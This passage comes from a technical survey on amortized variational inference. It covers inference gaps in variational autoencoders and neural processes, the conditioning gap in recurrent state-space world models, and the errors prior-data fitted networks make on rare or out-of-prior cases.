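A small gap therefore doesn't show that a model is correct. Both gaps are measured against the posterior of the learned model, and that model may be a poor description of how the data arose. In the earlier example, where x is z plus noise, training could produce a decoder that ignores z and always gives x the distribution N(0, 2). This model gives each observation the same probability as the correct model does, so no test on the observations alone can tell them apart. But in this model x contains no information about z, so the posterior is N(0, 1) for every x.

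An encoder that always outputs N(0, 1) then has approximation and amortization gaps of zero. At x = 6, however, the correct posterior is N(3, 1/2), and the encoder's output is 9.15 nats away from it. Variational autoencoders can fail similarly when the latent variable carries no information and its posterior collapses to the prior. One reason to phase in the entropy term is to prevent this.

### New images and overfitting

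An encoder can also fit its training images well and do worse on new ones. Cremer and colleagues trained models on 50,000 clothing images and tracked both gaps on a small sample of training images and on held-out images. The approximation gap was about the same for both, which suggests that the posteriors of new images were no harder for a Gaussian to fit. But in all the models, the encoder overfitted more than the decoder.

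A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on training images, but it overfitted. By the end of training, the model with the larger encoder had about the same log p(x) on held-out images as a model with a flow, but a much lower ELBO. Cremer and colleagues suggest that a richer output distribution may be the better choice when users need fast answers about new cases. Users who can wait need to worry less about encoder overfitting because they can ignore the encoder and run direct inference on each new image.

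Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, argue that limiting the encoder can improve the generative model as well. They rewrite the training objective as

average log p(x) − the smallest average KL divergence that any allowed encoder can achieve

The subtracted term penalizes generative models whose posteriors the encoder can't fit. A less flexible encoder makes this penalty stronger. On small data sets, where a decoder can easily overfit, the stronger penalty may help as a form of regularization.

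They limited the encoder in two ways, by adding random noise to its input during training and by capping the size of its weights. Both methods push the encoder to give similar outputs for similar images. The table shows their results on test images for a version trained on the average of the noisy and ordinary objectives. OMNIGLOT contains handwritten characters, and Caltech 101 Silhouettes contains outlines of objects.

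| Test images | Log p(x), ordinary encoder | Log p(x), noisy input | Inference gap, ordinary encoder | Inference gap, noisy input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −86.93 | −86.46 | 8.54 | 6.34 |
| OMNIGLOT | −110.32 | −109.31 | 12.03 | 12.56 |
| Caltech 101 Silhouettes | −109.14 | −108.64 | 28.90 | 23.40 |

The generative model improved by 0.5 to 1 nat on every dataset. The inference gap shrank on two of them and grew slightly on OMNIGLOT. These gains depend on choosing the right amount of noise, because too much made the models underfit.

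Shu and colleagues also disagree with Cremer and colleagues about large encoders. Cremer and colleagues found that an overly large encoder increased the inference gap on new images but left log p(x) about the same. When Shu and colleagues used a larger encoder on digits, the inference gap on test images rose from 8.54 to 11.32 nats and log p(x) fell by 0.5 nats. Whether a larger encoder harms the decoder probably depends on the data and the networks, and both groups made this comparison only on small black-and-white images.

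The inference gap of 8.54 nats on new digits is about three times the 2.77 nats that Cremer and colleagues measured on training digits. The two groups used different networks and different estimates of log p(x), so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that gaps measured on training images can be a poor guide to errors on new ones.

### When a shared network can match direct inference

A larger encoder can reduce the gap on its training cases, but that doesn't show whether any network could close it completely. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, asked which generative models make this possible in principle. A shared function of the observation alone gives identical observations the same answer, so it can't be right about both if they need different answers.

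Their main result concerns models in which each observation has its own latent variable and the cases share only a set of global parameters. In such a model, the other observations can influence the best answer for a case only through the global parameters, and this influence is the same for all cases. Identical observations therefore have identical best answers, so an ideal function exists. The generative model in a variational autoencoder has this structure.

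The earlier Gaussian example shows how simple this function can be. Suppose every observation also includes the same unknown offset, about which we have no prior information. Margossian and Blei's formula then gives the best mean for case n as half the difference between x_n and the average of all the observations. That average is the same for every case, so the best mean is a linear function of x_n. A network has to learn only a slope, an intercept and a variance, however many cases there are. In a test with 10,000 simulated observations, the shared function reached the same ELBO as separate optimization in about a tenth of the time.

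Margossian and Blei also fitted a generative model to 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images. An inference network with two hidden layers matched separate optimization once each layer had at least 64 units, and it took about 25% less time. This does not necessarily conflict with the 4.22-nat gap that Cremer and colleagues found on the same kind of image with 200 units per layer, because Margossian and Blei used fewer images, a different model of the pixels and 5,000 passes through the data. They also let the generative model's parameters vary between the methods they compared. Since an ideal function exists for this type of model, the 4.22-nat gap must come from the network's limited capacity or from its training.

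The result doesn't extend to every model. In one of Margossian and Blei's simulated time series, each hidden value depends on the previous observation. A network that received only the current observation couldn't reach the optimum even with 20 units per layer, but one that received both observations needed only 4. For hidden Markov models, Margossian and Blei prove that in general no function of just part of the sequence can reach the optimum. This problem is related to the conditioning gap in world models.

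They suggest an informal test for engineers who have already trained an inference network. The engineer starts from the network's output for each case, optimizes it separately for a few steps, and checks whether the ELBO rises. If it does, the network may lack capacity, or its training may have got stuck. If it doesn't, the network could still be far from the optimum, because on some difficult problems the ELBO only starts to improve after many steps.

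### More recent measurements

*From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026), a paper on statistical models of repeated measurements from many individuals, separates the loss due to an encoder's limited capacity from the loss due to incomplete training. It uses the term amortization gap only for the first, which would remain even with the best weights the encoder could have. The second is a separate optimization gap. The procedure that Cremer and colleagues used measures the two together.

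The paper also analyses how a persistent gap affects the fitted generative model. The gap leaves a residual error in the convergence result, on the order of the square root of the sum of the amortization and optimization gaps. Reducing both gaps a hundredfold would reduce this error only about tenfold.

Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, tried to reduce the gap by adapting the encoder's weights to each observation. A second network takes the observation and outputs small changes to the weights of a trained encoder, which then produces the approximate posterior. This still takes one forward pass, unlike methods that refine the posterior for each observation. Setting all the changes to zero gives back the original encoder, so the best possible ELBO can't be lower than before, though Pollastro and colleagues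 note that this doesn't guarantee training will find an improvement.

Their cleanest test used 5,000 simulated observations, each consisting of three numbers generated from two latent numbers. They fixed the decoder to the true generative process, so it couldn't adapt to the encoder and any error had to come from inference. The adaptive encoder gave more accurate posteriors and a smaller amortization gap than the original encoder, which had a single hidden layer with two units. It also matched ordinary encoders with substantially more parameters. They measured all these results on the training data, so the test doesn't address overfitting.

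Experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and OMNIGLOT, each repeated ten times, showed consistent, statistically significant improvements in the ELBO on new images. The gaps weren't estimated on these datasets because the true generative process is unknown. Because the decoder kept training, a higher ELBO could mean better inference, a better generative model or both.

Researchers can also skip the ELBO and compare an amortized posterior directly with a long sampling run. *Neural Diffusion Intensity Models for Point Process Data* (2026), which models events that occur at random times, reports that the amortized posterior closely tracks the results of a Markov chain after its first 10,000 steps are discarded. To check for overfitting, the paper also measures how the distance between the two changes with the amount of training data. This kind of comparison gives the total error, including any approximation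 gap, but only where a long run is feasible.

### A gap that comes from averaging the data

Researchers had to measure the amortization gap in the experiments so far, but Young (2026) derives it from a network's design in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability model of unknown functions, such as how temperature varies along a road. A formula gives the exact posterior from n measurements, but the computation grows as n³. A neural process replaces the formula with a network whose computation grows only in proportion to n.

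The network converts each measurement into a list of d numerical features. It averages these lists over all the measurements (mean pooling) and uses the average to output a Gaussian over the latent variables. In Young's analysis the true posterior is also Gaussian, so the approximation gap is zero. But the average can leave out information that the posterior depends on.

Young's smallest example has one feature, √2 cos(πx), for a measurement at location x between 0 and 1. Measurements at 0.10 and 0.90 have features of 1.35 and −1.35, and measurements at 0.45 and 0.55 have features of 0.22 and −0.22, so both pairs average to zero. But the posterior variance depends on the squares of the features, and it is 0.30 for the widely spaced pair and 0.94 for the close pair. The network receives a zero in both cases, so it has to output the same variance for both. Adding layers after the average can't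 fix this, because averaging has already removed the information that distinguishes the pairs.

With d features, the average contains d numbers, but the posterior's covariance has d(d + 1)/2 free values. For three features, those counts are 3 and 6. Second-order pooling averages the products of all pairs of features, including the squares, which keeps the information missing from the plain average.

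Young proves that with mean pooling, the gap in the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of measurements. With one feature, the gap approaches 1/(8n) as n grows. For 50 measurements this is 0.0025 nats, and a simulation gave the same figure. With second-order pooling, the predicted gap shrinks as 1/n². The table shows simulated results for three features, in nats.

| Measurements | Mean pooling | Second-order pooling |
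|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0082 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 0.0052 | 0.00053 |
| 500 | 0.0014 | 0.000028 |

The fitted rates were n^−0.81 and n^−1.75, fairly close to the predictions. The advantage of second-order pooling depends on the number of features. With eight features and 50 measurements, both methods had a gap of 0.0017 nats, because the extra features carried very little weight in the posterior.

These gaps are thousands of times smaller than those on photographs, but the problems are far simpler. Young assumes that the data come from a known Gaussian process, that the decoder is linear in the latent variables, and that the features match the process's mathematical structure. Standard neural processes use nonlinear decoders, so the exact rates may not carry over to them.

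A smaller amortization gap also doesn't remove the other errors Young identifies. In an exact Gaussian process, the variance of a forecast depends on the locations of the measurements but not on their values. The neural process mixes locations and values in its average, so its variance changes when the values do. In a trained network, most of this unwanted variation stayed at about the same level from 5 measurements to 1,000. Young recommends calculating the variance from the locations alone when the data come from one known process. But if the network has to handle many kinds of functions, the values help identify which kind it has been given, and leaving them out could make the forecasts worse.

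## Inference errors in world models that follow events over time

A world model receives one observation at a time, whereas an image encoder receives all the evidence about its latent variables at once. A later observation can therefore change what the world model should infer about an earlier state.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and the latent variable is its position there: left, middle or right. From the way the ball rolled in, a tracking system should give these positions probabilities of 45%, 10% and 45%. One step later, a ball on the left or right comes out on its own side 99.9% of the time, and a ball in the middle is equally likely to come out on either side. If the ball comes out on the left, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 89.91%, 10% and 0.09% that it had been on the left, in the middle or on the right.

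Filtering infers a state from past and present observations only, which gives 45%, 10% and 45% here. Smoothing also uses later observations, which gives the much more confident second answer. A robot that has to act now can only filter, because later observations don't exist yet. Engineers who train a world model on recordings have the whole sequence, so they can use either.

### The recurrent state-space model

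Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced the recurrent state-space model as part of PlaNet, an agent that learns to control simulated robots from camera images. The later Dreamer agents use it too. Its state consists of a deterministic memory, h, and a latent variable, z. With x for the image and a for the action, each step t works like this:

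1. A recurrent network computes the memory h_t from h_{t−1}, z_{t−1} and a_{t−1}.
2. A second network outputs the prior p(z_t | h_t), a forecast of the latent variable before the new image arrives.
3. When the image arrives, the encoder outputs the approximate posterior q(z_t | h_t, x_t).
4. A decoder predicts the image and the reward from h_t and z_t.

The third step is amortized inference. Training raises an ELBO that is a sum over the steps of each recorded sequence, with similar terms for the rewards:

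Σ_t ( E_q[ log p(x_t | h_t, z_t) ] − KL( q(z_t | h_t, x_t) || p(z_t | h_t) ) )

The KL term trains the prior to predict what the encoder will infer from the next image. The encoder receives no images later than the one it is encoding. Hafner and colleagues chose this filtering encoder because they wanted to plan with the model, though they noted that smoothing, which also uses later images, is possible during training.

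In one set of experiments, planning worked well only when the model's state had both random and deterministic parts. A model with purely random transitions has trouble keeping information over many steps. If the transitions are purely deterministic, the model can't represent several possible futures, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes.

To choose an action, PlaNet starts from the encoder's belief about the current state and samples many candidate action sequences. For each one, it repeatedly applies the memory network and the prior to imagine future states, and adds up the predicted rewards. It samples new candidates close to the best ones, repeats this several times, takes the first action and plans again after the next image. Dreamer agents instead use imagined sequences to train a network that chooses actions. Both methods use the encoder only for the starting state of each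 imagined sequence, so all later states depend on the prior.

This design is still widely used. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the recurrent state-space model as a common structure for world models, and *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same division between prior and posterior in DreamerV3, which uses discrete latent variables. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists variants that replace the recurrent network with a transformer or another sequence model. This replacement doesn't by itself give the encoder access to later observations.

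### Misreading the present and mispredicting the future

A world model's forecast can be wrong because the encoder inferred the current state incorrectly, because the model learned the wrong dynamics, or because errors accumulated over the rollout, the sequence of imagined steps. For example, suppose a trolley moves 1 metre per step, but the learned dynamics move it 1.05 metres. The encoder also places the trolley 0.2 metres too far ahead, although exact inference would have placed it correctly. The forecast is wrong by 0.25 metres after one imagined step and 0.95 metres after 15. If a new image arrived at every step and the encoder made the same mistake each time, the error would return to 0.2 metres with each image.

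Only the misreading can count as an amortization error. Exact inference in the same model would remove its 0.2 metres of error but leave the other 0.75, because the law of change is part of the generative model. Even a misreading may come partly from the variational family, as inference errors did in image models. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that further computation on each state narrowed the amortization gap in DreamerV3, but the evidence is how well the model reconstructed images, which measures the gap only indirectly.

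Error accumulation is a problem because training compares the prior with the encoder's estimate only one step ahead. Hafner and colleagues point out that, in a model with limited capacity, the best one-step predictor is generally not the best at longer forecasts. They proposed an extra training term for longer forecasts, though their final agent didn't need it. In *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024) put the reasonable maximum rollout length at around 15 to 20 imagined steps, depending on the environment.

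These errors can also cause one another. The encoder and the transition model are trained together, so an encoder that receives only part of the evidence can distort the dynamics the transition model learns.

### The conditioning gap

*Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (Bayer, Soelch and colleagues, 2021) shows that when an encoder receives only part of the evidence on which the true posterior depends, ELBO training leads it to learn something other than the filtering belief.

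Let C be the evidence the encoder receives and m the evidence it doesn't. Every case with the same C gets the same answer q(z), whatever m turns out to be. Training therefore minimizes the average KL divergence over the possible values of m:

E_m[ KL( q(z) || p(z | C, m) ) ] = Σ_z q(z) ( log q(z) − E_m[ log p(z | C, m) ] )

Now let g(z) = exp( E_m[ log p(z | C, m) ] ), and let S be the sum of g(z) over all z. The right-hand side becomes

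KL( q || g/S ) − log S

This is smallest when q = g/S, and the remaining −log S is the conditioning gap for this C. Bayer and colleagues define the overall gap as the average of these gaps over C.

For the ball, C is everything up to the moment it disappears, and m is the side where it comes out. The two sides are equally likely, so g is the square root of the product of the two posteriors. For the left position, g is √(0.8991 × 0.0009) = 0.028, and the right position gives the same value. For the middle, g is 0.1. The sum of g over the three positions, S, is 0.157, and dividing g by S gives the best shared answer. The table shows how well each possible answer would do if the encoder used it for both futures.

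| Answer used for both futures | Left | Middle | Right | Average KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior if the ball comes out on the left | 89.91% | 10% | 0.09% | 3.10 |
| Posterior if the ball comes out on the right | 0.09% | 10% | 89.91% | 3.10 |
| Filtering belief | 45% | 10% | 45% | 2.49 |
| Best shared answer | 18% | 64% | 18% | 1.85 |

The best shared answer puts most of the probability on the middle, a position with a probability of only 10% in either future. Averaging logarithms gives a low probability to any position that is almost impossible in one future. The left position is very likely in one future, but it loses most of its probability because it is almost impossible if the ball comes out on the right. The middle is favored because neither future rules it out.

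Neither a larger encoder nor a richer variational family can reduce this error, because the encoder's input is the same in both futures and 1.85 nats is the minimum over all possible shared answers. The approximation and amortization gaps add to this minimum.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The earlier proof about log loss implies that the best shared answer with the simulator route would be the correct filtering belief.

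The conditioning gap disappears when the missing evidence contains no further information about the state. Bayer and colleagues describe two cases where this is approximately true. Either the environment is deterministic, so the previous state determines the next one, or the current observation reveals the whole state.

Whether this is an amortization error depends partly on how the term is defined. It could count as one, since it arises because a single function with a restricted input serves many cases, and direct inference on the full sequence would avoid it. But Bayer and colleagues treat it as a third cause of poor inference, separate from the amortization gap, because even a perfect network with that input would make the error.

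### What the gap does to the learned model

Bayer and colleagues use a small Gaussian example to show that inference errors can also make the generative model worse. The observations follow N(0, 1). In the model, z follows N(0, 1) and x is a × z plus noise with variance 0.1, where a is learned. With a = √0.9, the model matches the data exactly, and the posterior for each x has a variance of 0.1.

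Suppose, as an extreme case, that the encoder receives no evidence. Its correct belief would be the prior, N(0, 1), but the best shared approximation is N(0, 0.1), which is far too confident. The paper prints an even smaller variance, but averaging the logs of Gaussians with equal variance leaves that variance unchanged. The shared approximation's average KL divergence from the true posterior is 4.5 nats, so the correct model's average ELBO is −5.92, although its average log-probability is −1.42.

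At a = 0, the latent variable has no effect on x, and the encoder can match the posterior exactly. The ELBO is then −4.77, its maximum over a. Training therefore leads to a model in which the observations have a variance of 0.1, a tenth of the true value. This model describes the data much worse, but it has a higher ELBO because it makes inference easier. Decoders in image models adapted to their encoders in a similar way, but a better encoder could reduce the problem in those models.

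Bayer and colleagues tested this on real data, avoiding cases where the gap should vanish. They used drone flights with only the drone's position as the observation, average car speeds at one sensor on a motorway near Seattle, and handwritten digits given to the model one row at a time from top to bottom. They compared encoders that receive past and present observations, encoders that also receive the first seven observations when inferring the initial state, and encoders that receive the whole sequence. The table gives the ELBO (higher is better), with a dash where there is no result.

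| Data | Past and present | With early look at seven steps | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flights (test) | – | 2.13 | 2.41 |
| Motorway traffic (test) | −2.97 | −2.75 | −2.78 |
| Digits, row by row | −98.99 | – | −88.45 |

The two models differ most on digits, where the top rows of a 3, an 8 and a 9 can look alike and the later rows show which digit it is. Bayer and colleagues generated 10,000 digits from each model and sorted them with a classifier. The model with the restricted encoder matched the right frequencies only for 1s and 3s. The other model produced nearly all digits about equally often, but too few 5s. On traffic, giving the encoder an early look at seven steps worked as well on test data as giving it the whole sequence.

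A higher ELBO could come from better inference alone. So for the drone and traffic forecasts, Bayer and colleagues replaced each model's encoder with a particle filter, a sampling method that estimates the current state using only the generative model. On the drone data, the fully conditioned model's forecasts were almost always more accurate. Since both models got their starting states the same way, the difference must come from the generative models.

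### When a flawed scheme works well

Bayer and colleagues list PlaNet's encoder among those that lack future observations, yet PlaNet and Dreamer learn many control tasks well. Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the reason. They fault the assumption that, given the previous state, the last action and the current observation, the belief about the current state doesn't depend on later events. Under this assumption, the ELBO can't in general equal the log-probability of the data, even for a linear model with Gaussian noise.

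They give the example of a stranger who tells us there is a hamster in a box. We believe the stranger, and then a cat jumps out. With smoothing, we can conclude that the stranger lied. If we can't revise our earlier belief, the only remaining explanation is that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. A world model that can't revise its earlier beliefs has to attribute every surprise to the environment's dynamics, so it learns that the environment is more random than it is.

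An experiment on 1,000 simulated sequences of 50 steps, from a linear model with a known transition variance of 0.01, confirmed this. Training with the filtering assumption produced a variance much larger than 0.01, and the model's inferred distributions over states were worse than those of an exact filter. Training with smoothing recovered the true variance and learned a transition matrix about ten times closer to the true one. A neural network that received the later observations did as well as exact smoothing, so the errors came from the training objective, not from the use of a network.

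Becker and Neumann then tested agents on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks. They gave the recurrent state-space model a smoothing encoder by adding a second recurrent network that runs backwards over the sequence. With this encoder, the agents did worse on the standard tasks, which are almost deterministic.

One proposed explanation is that the excess noise helps the agent. As it learns, the agent keeps reaching states the model was not trained on, where an overconfident model can mislead it. A model that overestimates randomness makes less confident forecasts, which protects the agent. The evidence is indirect, because the smoothing version also had an extra network that could have caused problems of its own.

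Bayer and colleagues have a simpler conjecture, that filtering encoders succeed because common test environments are deterministic and so have hardly any conditioning gap. This would explain why smoothing doesn't help on such tasks, but not why it made the agents worse.

Becker and Neumann also built a new model, the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network. It applies the Kalman filter equations to a learned latent state, so it can smooth during training and filter during use without extra parameters. It also represents uncertainty about its learned dynamics by randomly switching off parts of the transition network (dropout). It matched the original on the standard tasks only when it used this dropout.

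To create tasks where randomness matters, they added noise to the actions in four of the control tasks and made the observations less informative in one of three ways:

- Moving discs or walls covered part of the image.
- An image arrived only once every four to eight steps, which they tested with and without the added noise.
- Images were equally rare, but readings of the robot's own body arrived at every step.

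The new model earned more reward in all three settings, especially when walls blocked the agent's view and it had to remember what it couldn't see. With missing images, its advantage was larger when the actions were noisy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because the new model also changes the architecture and the treatment of uncertainty. But the results are consistent with smoothing helping, since the old model fell further behind where an accurate estimate of the noise should matter most.

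### Signals that fade in imagined rollouts

The planner can also lack the information it needs even when the encoder infers the current state well. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent state-space model on 96,000 frames of expert driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. During training, they added a probe, a small network that estimates from the latent state whether there is an obstacle ahead. They then took 100 sequences with obstacles and 100 without, and applied the probe to states inferred from real images and to states that the model imagined from there.

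They measured the probe's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen obstacle case scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, which is 0.5 at chance. They also measured the difference between the two groups' average scores.

| State | AUC | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the image | 0.85 | 4.89 |
| 1 imagined step | 0.79 | 3.59 |
| 5 imagined steps | 0.77 | 3.01 |
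| 10 imagined steps | 0.74 | 2.54 |
| 15 imagined steps | 0.71 | 2.11 |

Nearly half of the total loss in the score difference occurs in the first imagined step. The encoder has already run by then, so better amortized inference wouldn't restore the signal. Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to errors in the transition model's learned dynamics, whose effects accumulate.

The planner measures uncertainty by how much the forecasts of five transition networks disagree. This measure didn't reveal the problem: as a detector of obstacles, it was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15. The five networks lost the information in the same way, so their forecasts still agreed.

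When the system received the obstacles' coordinates directly from the simulator, the car avoided all 28 obstacles in 11 episodes. In a test on one route without the coordinates, it avoided none of nine. But Kwon and colleagues removed six mechanisms at once, including the part of the planner's score that penalizes staying in lane behind an obstacle, so the test doesn't show how much the fading signal contributed to the failure.

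The study trained only one model. It also trained the probe on inferred states, so the probe may work less well on imagined ones for reasons unrelated to obstacles. Kwon and colleagues argue that a fixed mismatch between the two kinds of states would cause a single drop at the first step, whereas the signal kept declining. That is reasonable, but a mismatch that grows as the imagined states drift would also make the signal keep declining. They say that training a probe on imagined states would be the clean test.

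### Using the error as a warning

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) use the difference between prior and posterior to make robots safer. They start with a safety filter, a program that takes over from a robot's usual controller when a proposed action looks dangerous. The filter relies on a danger score learned inside a DreamerV3 world model, so a mistake in the model can make a dangerous action look safe.

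At each step, Cao and Bansal's safety filter measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new observation. It uses recent distances to set a radius around the next prediction, searches within that radius for the state with the worst safety score, and bases its decision on that score. The radius grows when predictions have been poor, up to a limit that Cao and Bansal set from earlier recordings. The filter interferes little while the model predicts well.

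In one simulation, a car drove through a slippery region where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in any of the training data. With an existing method that relies on disagreement between several predictors, the car hit an obstacle because the predictors continued to agree, as they had in the driving study. The distance between predicted and inferred states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the region, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

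Cao and Bansal also tested a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures with each of four methods under three conditions, for 480 runs. Under ordinary conditions, every method rescued a significant number of the failures. When the images arrived ten steps late, the best of the other methods rescued half as many as theirs. Their method takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with about 18 for the others, but it is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times per second.

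In simulated tests with a robot arm, the method that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe had even fewer failures than Cao and Bansal's filter when the researchers disturbed the model, but it often stalled before finishing the task. The filter completed more tasks, but it reacts only to errors that have already appeared, and Cao and Bansal give no formal guarantee of safety. Their mathematical result limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. It assumes that new runs resemble the recordings used to set the limit, which may not hold once the filter changes what the robot does.

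The warning signal also can't distinguish between these errors. The distance was large both in the slippery region, where the law of change was wrong, and with late images, where the encoder was reading an out-of-date scene. Errors that leave the distance small are more dangerous. This can happen because the encoder takes the predicted state as an input, so if it relies heavily on a wrong prediction, the two states will agree.

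## Errors on rare and unfamiliar cases

Training lowers an inference network's average error, so it does little to prevent large errors on cases that were rare in the training data. Prior-data fitted networks are useful for studying this problem because engineers generate all the training data and can control which cases are rare.

### How prior-data fitted networks work

A prior-data fitted network is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, that makes predictions from tables of data. Suppose a hospital has a table of 500 patients. Most columns contain measurements such as age and blood pressure, and the last column, the label, shows whether the patient had to return to hospital. A statistician would normally fit a new model to this table. A prior-data fitted network instead takes the whole table and a new patient's measurements as input and, without changing its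 weights, outputs the probability that this patient will return.

The network can do this because it trained on millions of synthetic tables. Each training step works like this:

1. A program draws a random process from a prior, such as a web of causes and effects with randomly chosen functions.
2. The program uses that process to generate a table.
3. It splits the rows into a context, which the network receives with labels, and test rows, which the network receives without them.
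4. The network outputs a probability for each possible label of the test rows.
5. Training adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of the correct labels.

A whole table is therefore a single observation, and the process that produced it is the latent variable. As shown earlier for log loss, the best possible output is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages over every process that could have produced the table. *SelectPFN* (2026) contrasts this approach with networks that learn to infer the parameters of one fixed simulator. It also notes that TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network, is competitive with carefully tuned conventional methods on small and medium tables.

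### Comparison with long sampling runs

Researchers can't directly measure the amortization error of current networks, which is how far their predictions are from the posterior predictive distribution. To estimate that distribution, sampling methods would need the probability of a table under each candidate process. This probability is hard to compute because the processes contain hidden variables, abrupt jumps and varying numbers of parts.

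Hülskamp and colleagues therefore trained networks on a prior that sampling can handle, using 3.2 million tables of up to 4,608 rows for each network. The labels came from Bayesian neural networks, which are neural networks with a prior over their unknown weights. Each took four inputs and gave the probability of a yes-or-no label. The inputs were either Gaussian or came from the more realistic generator used to train TabICL, a current prior-data fitted network.

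The reference predictions are averages over 24 Markov chains per test process, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. Adding chains beyond about 12 helped little. The averages are still approximate, but they were more accurate than the networks' predictions. In an earlier comparison, by contrast, the sampling method did worse than the network it was meant to check.

The networks' log loss was only slightly worse than the reference at every context size. The gap depended on which table sizes were common in training. It appeared mainly on small contexts when all sizes were equally likely, which made small tables rare, and mainly on large contexts when the training data favoured small tables.

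Within tables, the error was also concentrated on inputs near the boundary where the prediction switches from one label to the other. The table shows results for the largest network with Gaussian inputs. Its last two columns give the network's KL divergence from the reference divided by a single chain's.

| Rows in context | Share of total error from the worst 10% of inputs | All table sizes equally likely in training | Small tables favoured in training |
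|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 60–66% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 4,096 | over 80% | 5.5 | 11 |

With 4,096 rows, the network trained on equally likely sizes made predictions outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of inputs, and the other network did so for two thirds. The networks were almost perfectly calibrated on average, so a test of overall calibration would not have revealed these errors.

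Hülskamp and colleagues also made the inputs 1.5 to 3 times larger than in training. The correct answer was still well defined, because the process that turns inputs into labels hadn't changed. The gap grew with the scale of the inputs at every context size of 64 rows or more.

When the networks predicted numbers instead of labels, the gap at intermediate context sizes came almost entirely from processes with little noise. At the largest context sizes, the networks did better than the reference on some of these processes, so the gap there partly reflects errors in the reference.

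### Shared and removable error

Without a reference, researchers can still train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. Suppose K networks give forecasts q_1 to q_K, whose average is q̄. For the posterior predictive distribution π,

average of KL(π || q_k) = KL(π || q̄) + averaging gain

The first term on the right, which Hülskamp and colleagues call the shared error, is the error that remains after averaging the forecasts. The second term, the removable error, is never negative and is zero only if the networks agree.

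In the pump example, the correct probability that a grinding pump seizes was 42%. The table shows the errors, in nats, for two pairs of networks.

| Forecasts | Average error | Shared error | Removable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 0.049 | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0 |

The removable error equals the average log loss of the individual networks minus the log loss of their averaged forecast. Both losses can be measured on synthetic tables, and the unknown minimum loss cancels out in the subtraction. The shared error still contains that minimum, so measuring the shared error requires a reference. Without one, the second pair of networks would seem to have no error.

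Hülskamp and colleagues used this method on networks trained with a realistic prior. The part of the error caused by the limited number of training tables fell roughly in inverse proportion to that number. Disagreement between separately trained networks fell quickly at first but flattened after about 10,000 tables. From there to the largest training sets, the share of predictions on which two TabICL-type networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Increasing the number of parameters from 1.5 million to 9 million reduced this share from 7.5% to 5.9%.

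They suggest that the remaining disagreement comes from inputs that are rare under the prior. These inputs contribute little to the training loss, so extra training or capacity barely changes the predictions for them. This explanation fits the results from the simpler prior, where a small share of inputs accounted for most of the error, but they did not test it directly.

Averaging the forecasts of several networks, a method called deep ensembling, removes this part of the error. On 30 real datasets, ensembles of four or eight small networks improved the average log-probability of the correct label by 1.7% to 3.1% compared with a typical member. With eight full-size networks of 27.5 million parameters each, the gain on 170 datasets was 0.8%. This gain stayed about the same after each of three training stages, even though every network improved.

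Because the logarithm is concave, the averaged forecast's log loss can't exceed the average log loss of its members, whatever process produced the data. But it can do worse than the best member, and it doesn't reduce errors that all the networks make. It also gives up some of the speed of amortization, because eight networks need eight times the computation of one for each prediction. Averaging four of the eight full-size networks provided about 85% of the gain.

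### Cases that the prior could not have produced

On real data, a prediction can also be wrong because the context contains too little information or because the training prior doesn't match reality. Hülskamp and colleagues separate these causes by comparing a network with an ideal predictor that has access to the true process behind each dataset. The network's extra log loss is

prior error + λ × (amortization error + context error)

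where λ is the share of real cases that the training prior could have produced.

The context error is the loss that remains under exact Bayesian inference because the data leave the process uncertain. For a grinding pump, the exact forecast is a 42% chance of seizing, but the true chance is 60% with a worn bearing and 10% with a clogged filter. Averaged over the two faults, the exact forecast's log loss is 0.13 nats higher than that of a mechanic who has opened the pump and knows the fault. The 60% forecast from the earlier example would add an amortization error of 0.07 nats.

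The prior error arises when real cases differ from the training cases. If the mechanic starts working in a town with older pumps, where half of the faults are worn bearings, the correct forecast for a grinding pump is 54%. A network trained on the old 80/20 mix would still forecast 42%, even with no amortization error. The prior error can also be negative if the network happens to handle the real cases well. Hülskamp and colleagues leave measuring it as an open problem.

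Suppose a pump whistles, but in the training simulator neither a clogged filter nor a worn bearing ever causes a whistle. The joint probability of the whistle with each cause is then zero, which makes the evidence zero, and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. The posterior is therefore undefined, and so is the amortization error. The network still outputs a forecast, but training never constrained this output, which depends on the network's architecture and how it extrapolates.

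A forecast can still be good when there is no target. Hülskamp and colleagues note that some networks trained on sufficiently diverse tasks generalize beyond their prior. But such a forecast can't be justified as an approximation to Bayesian inference under the training prior.

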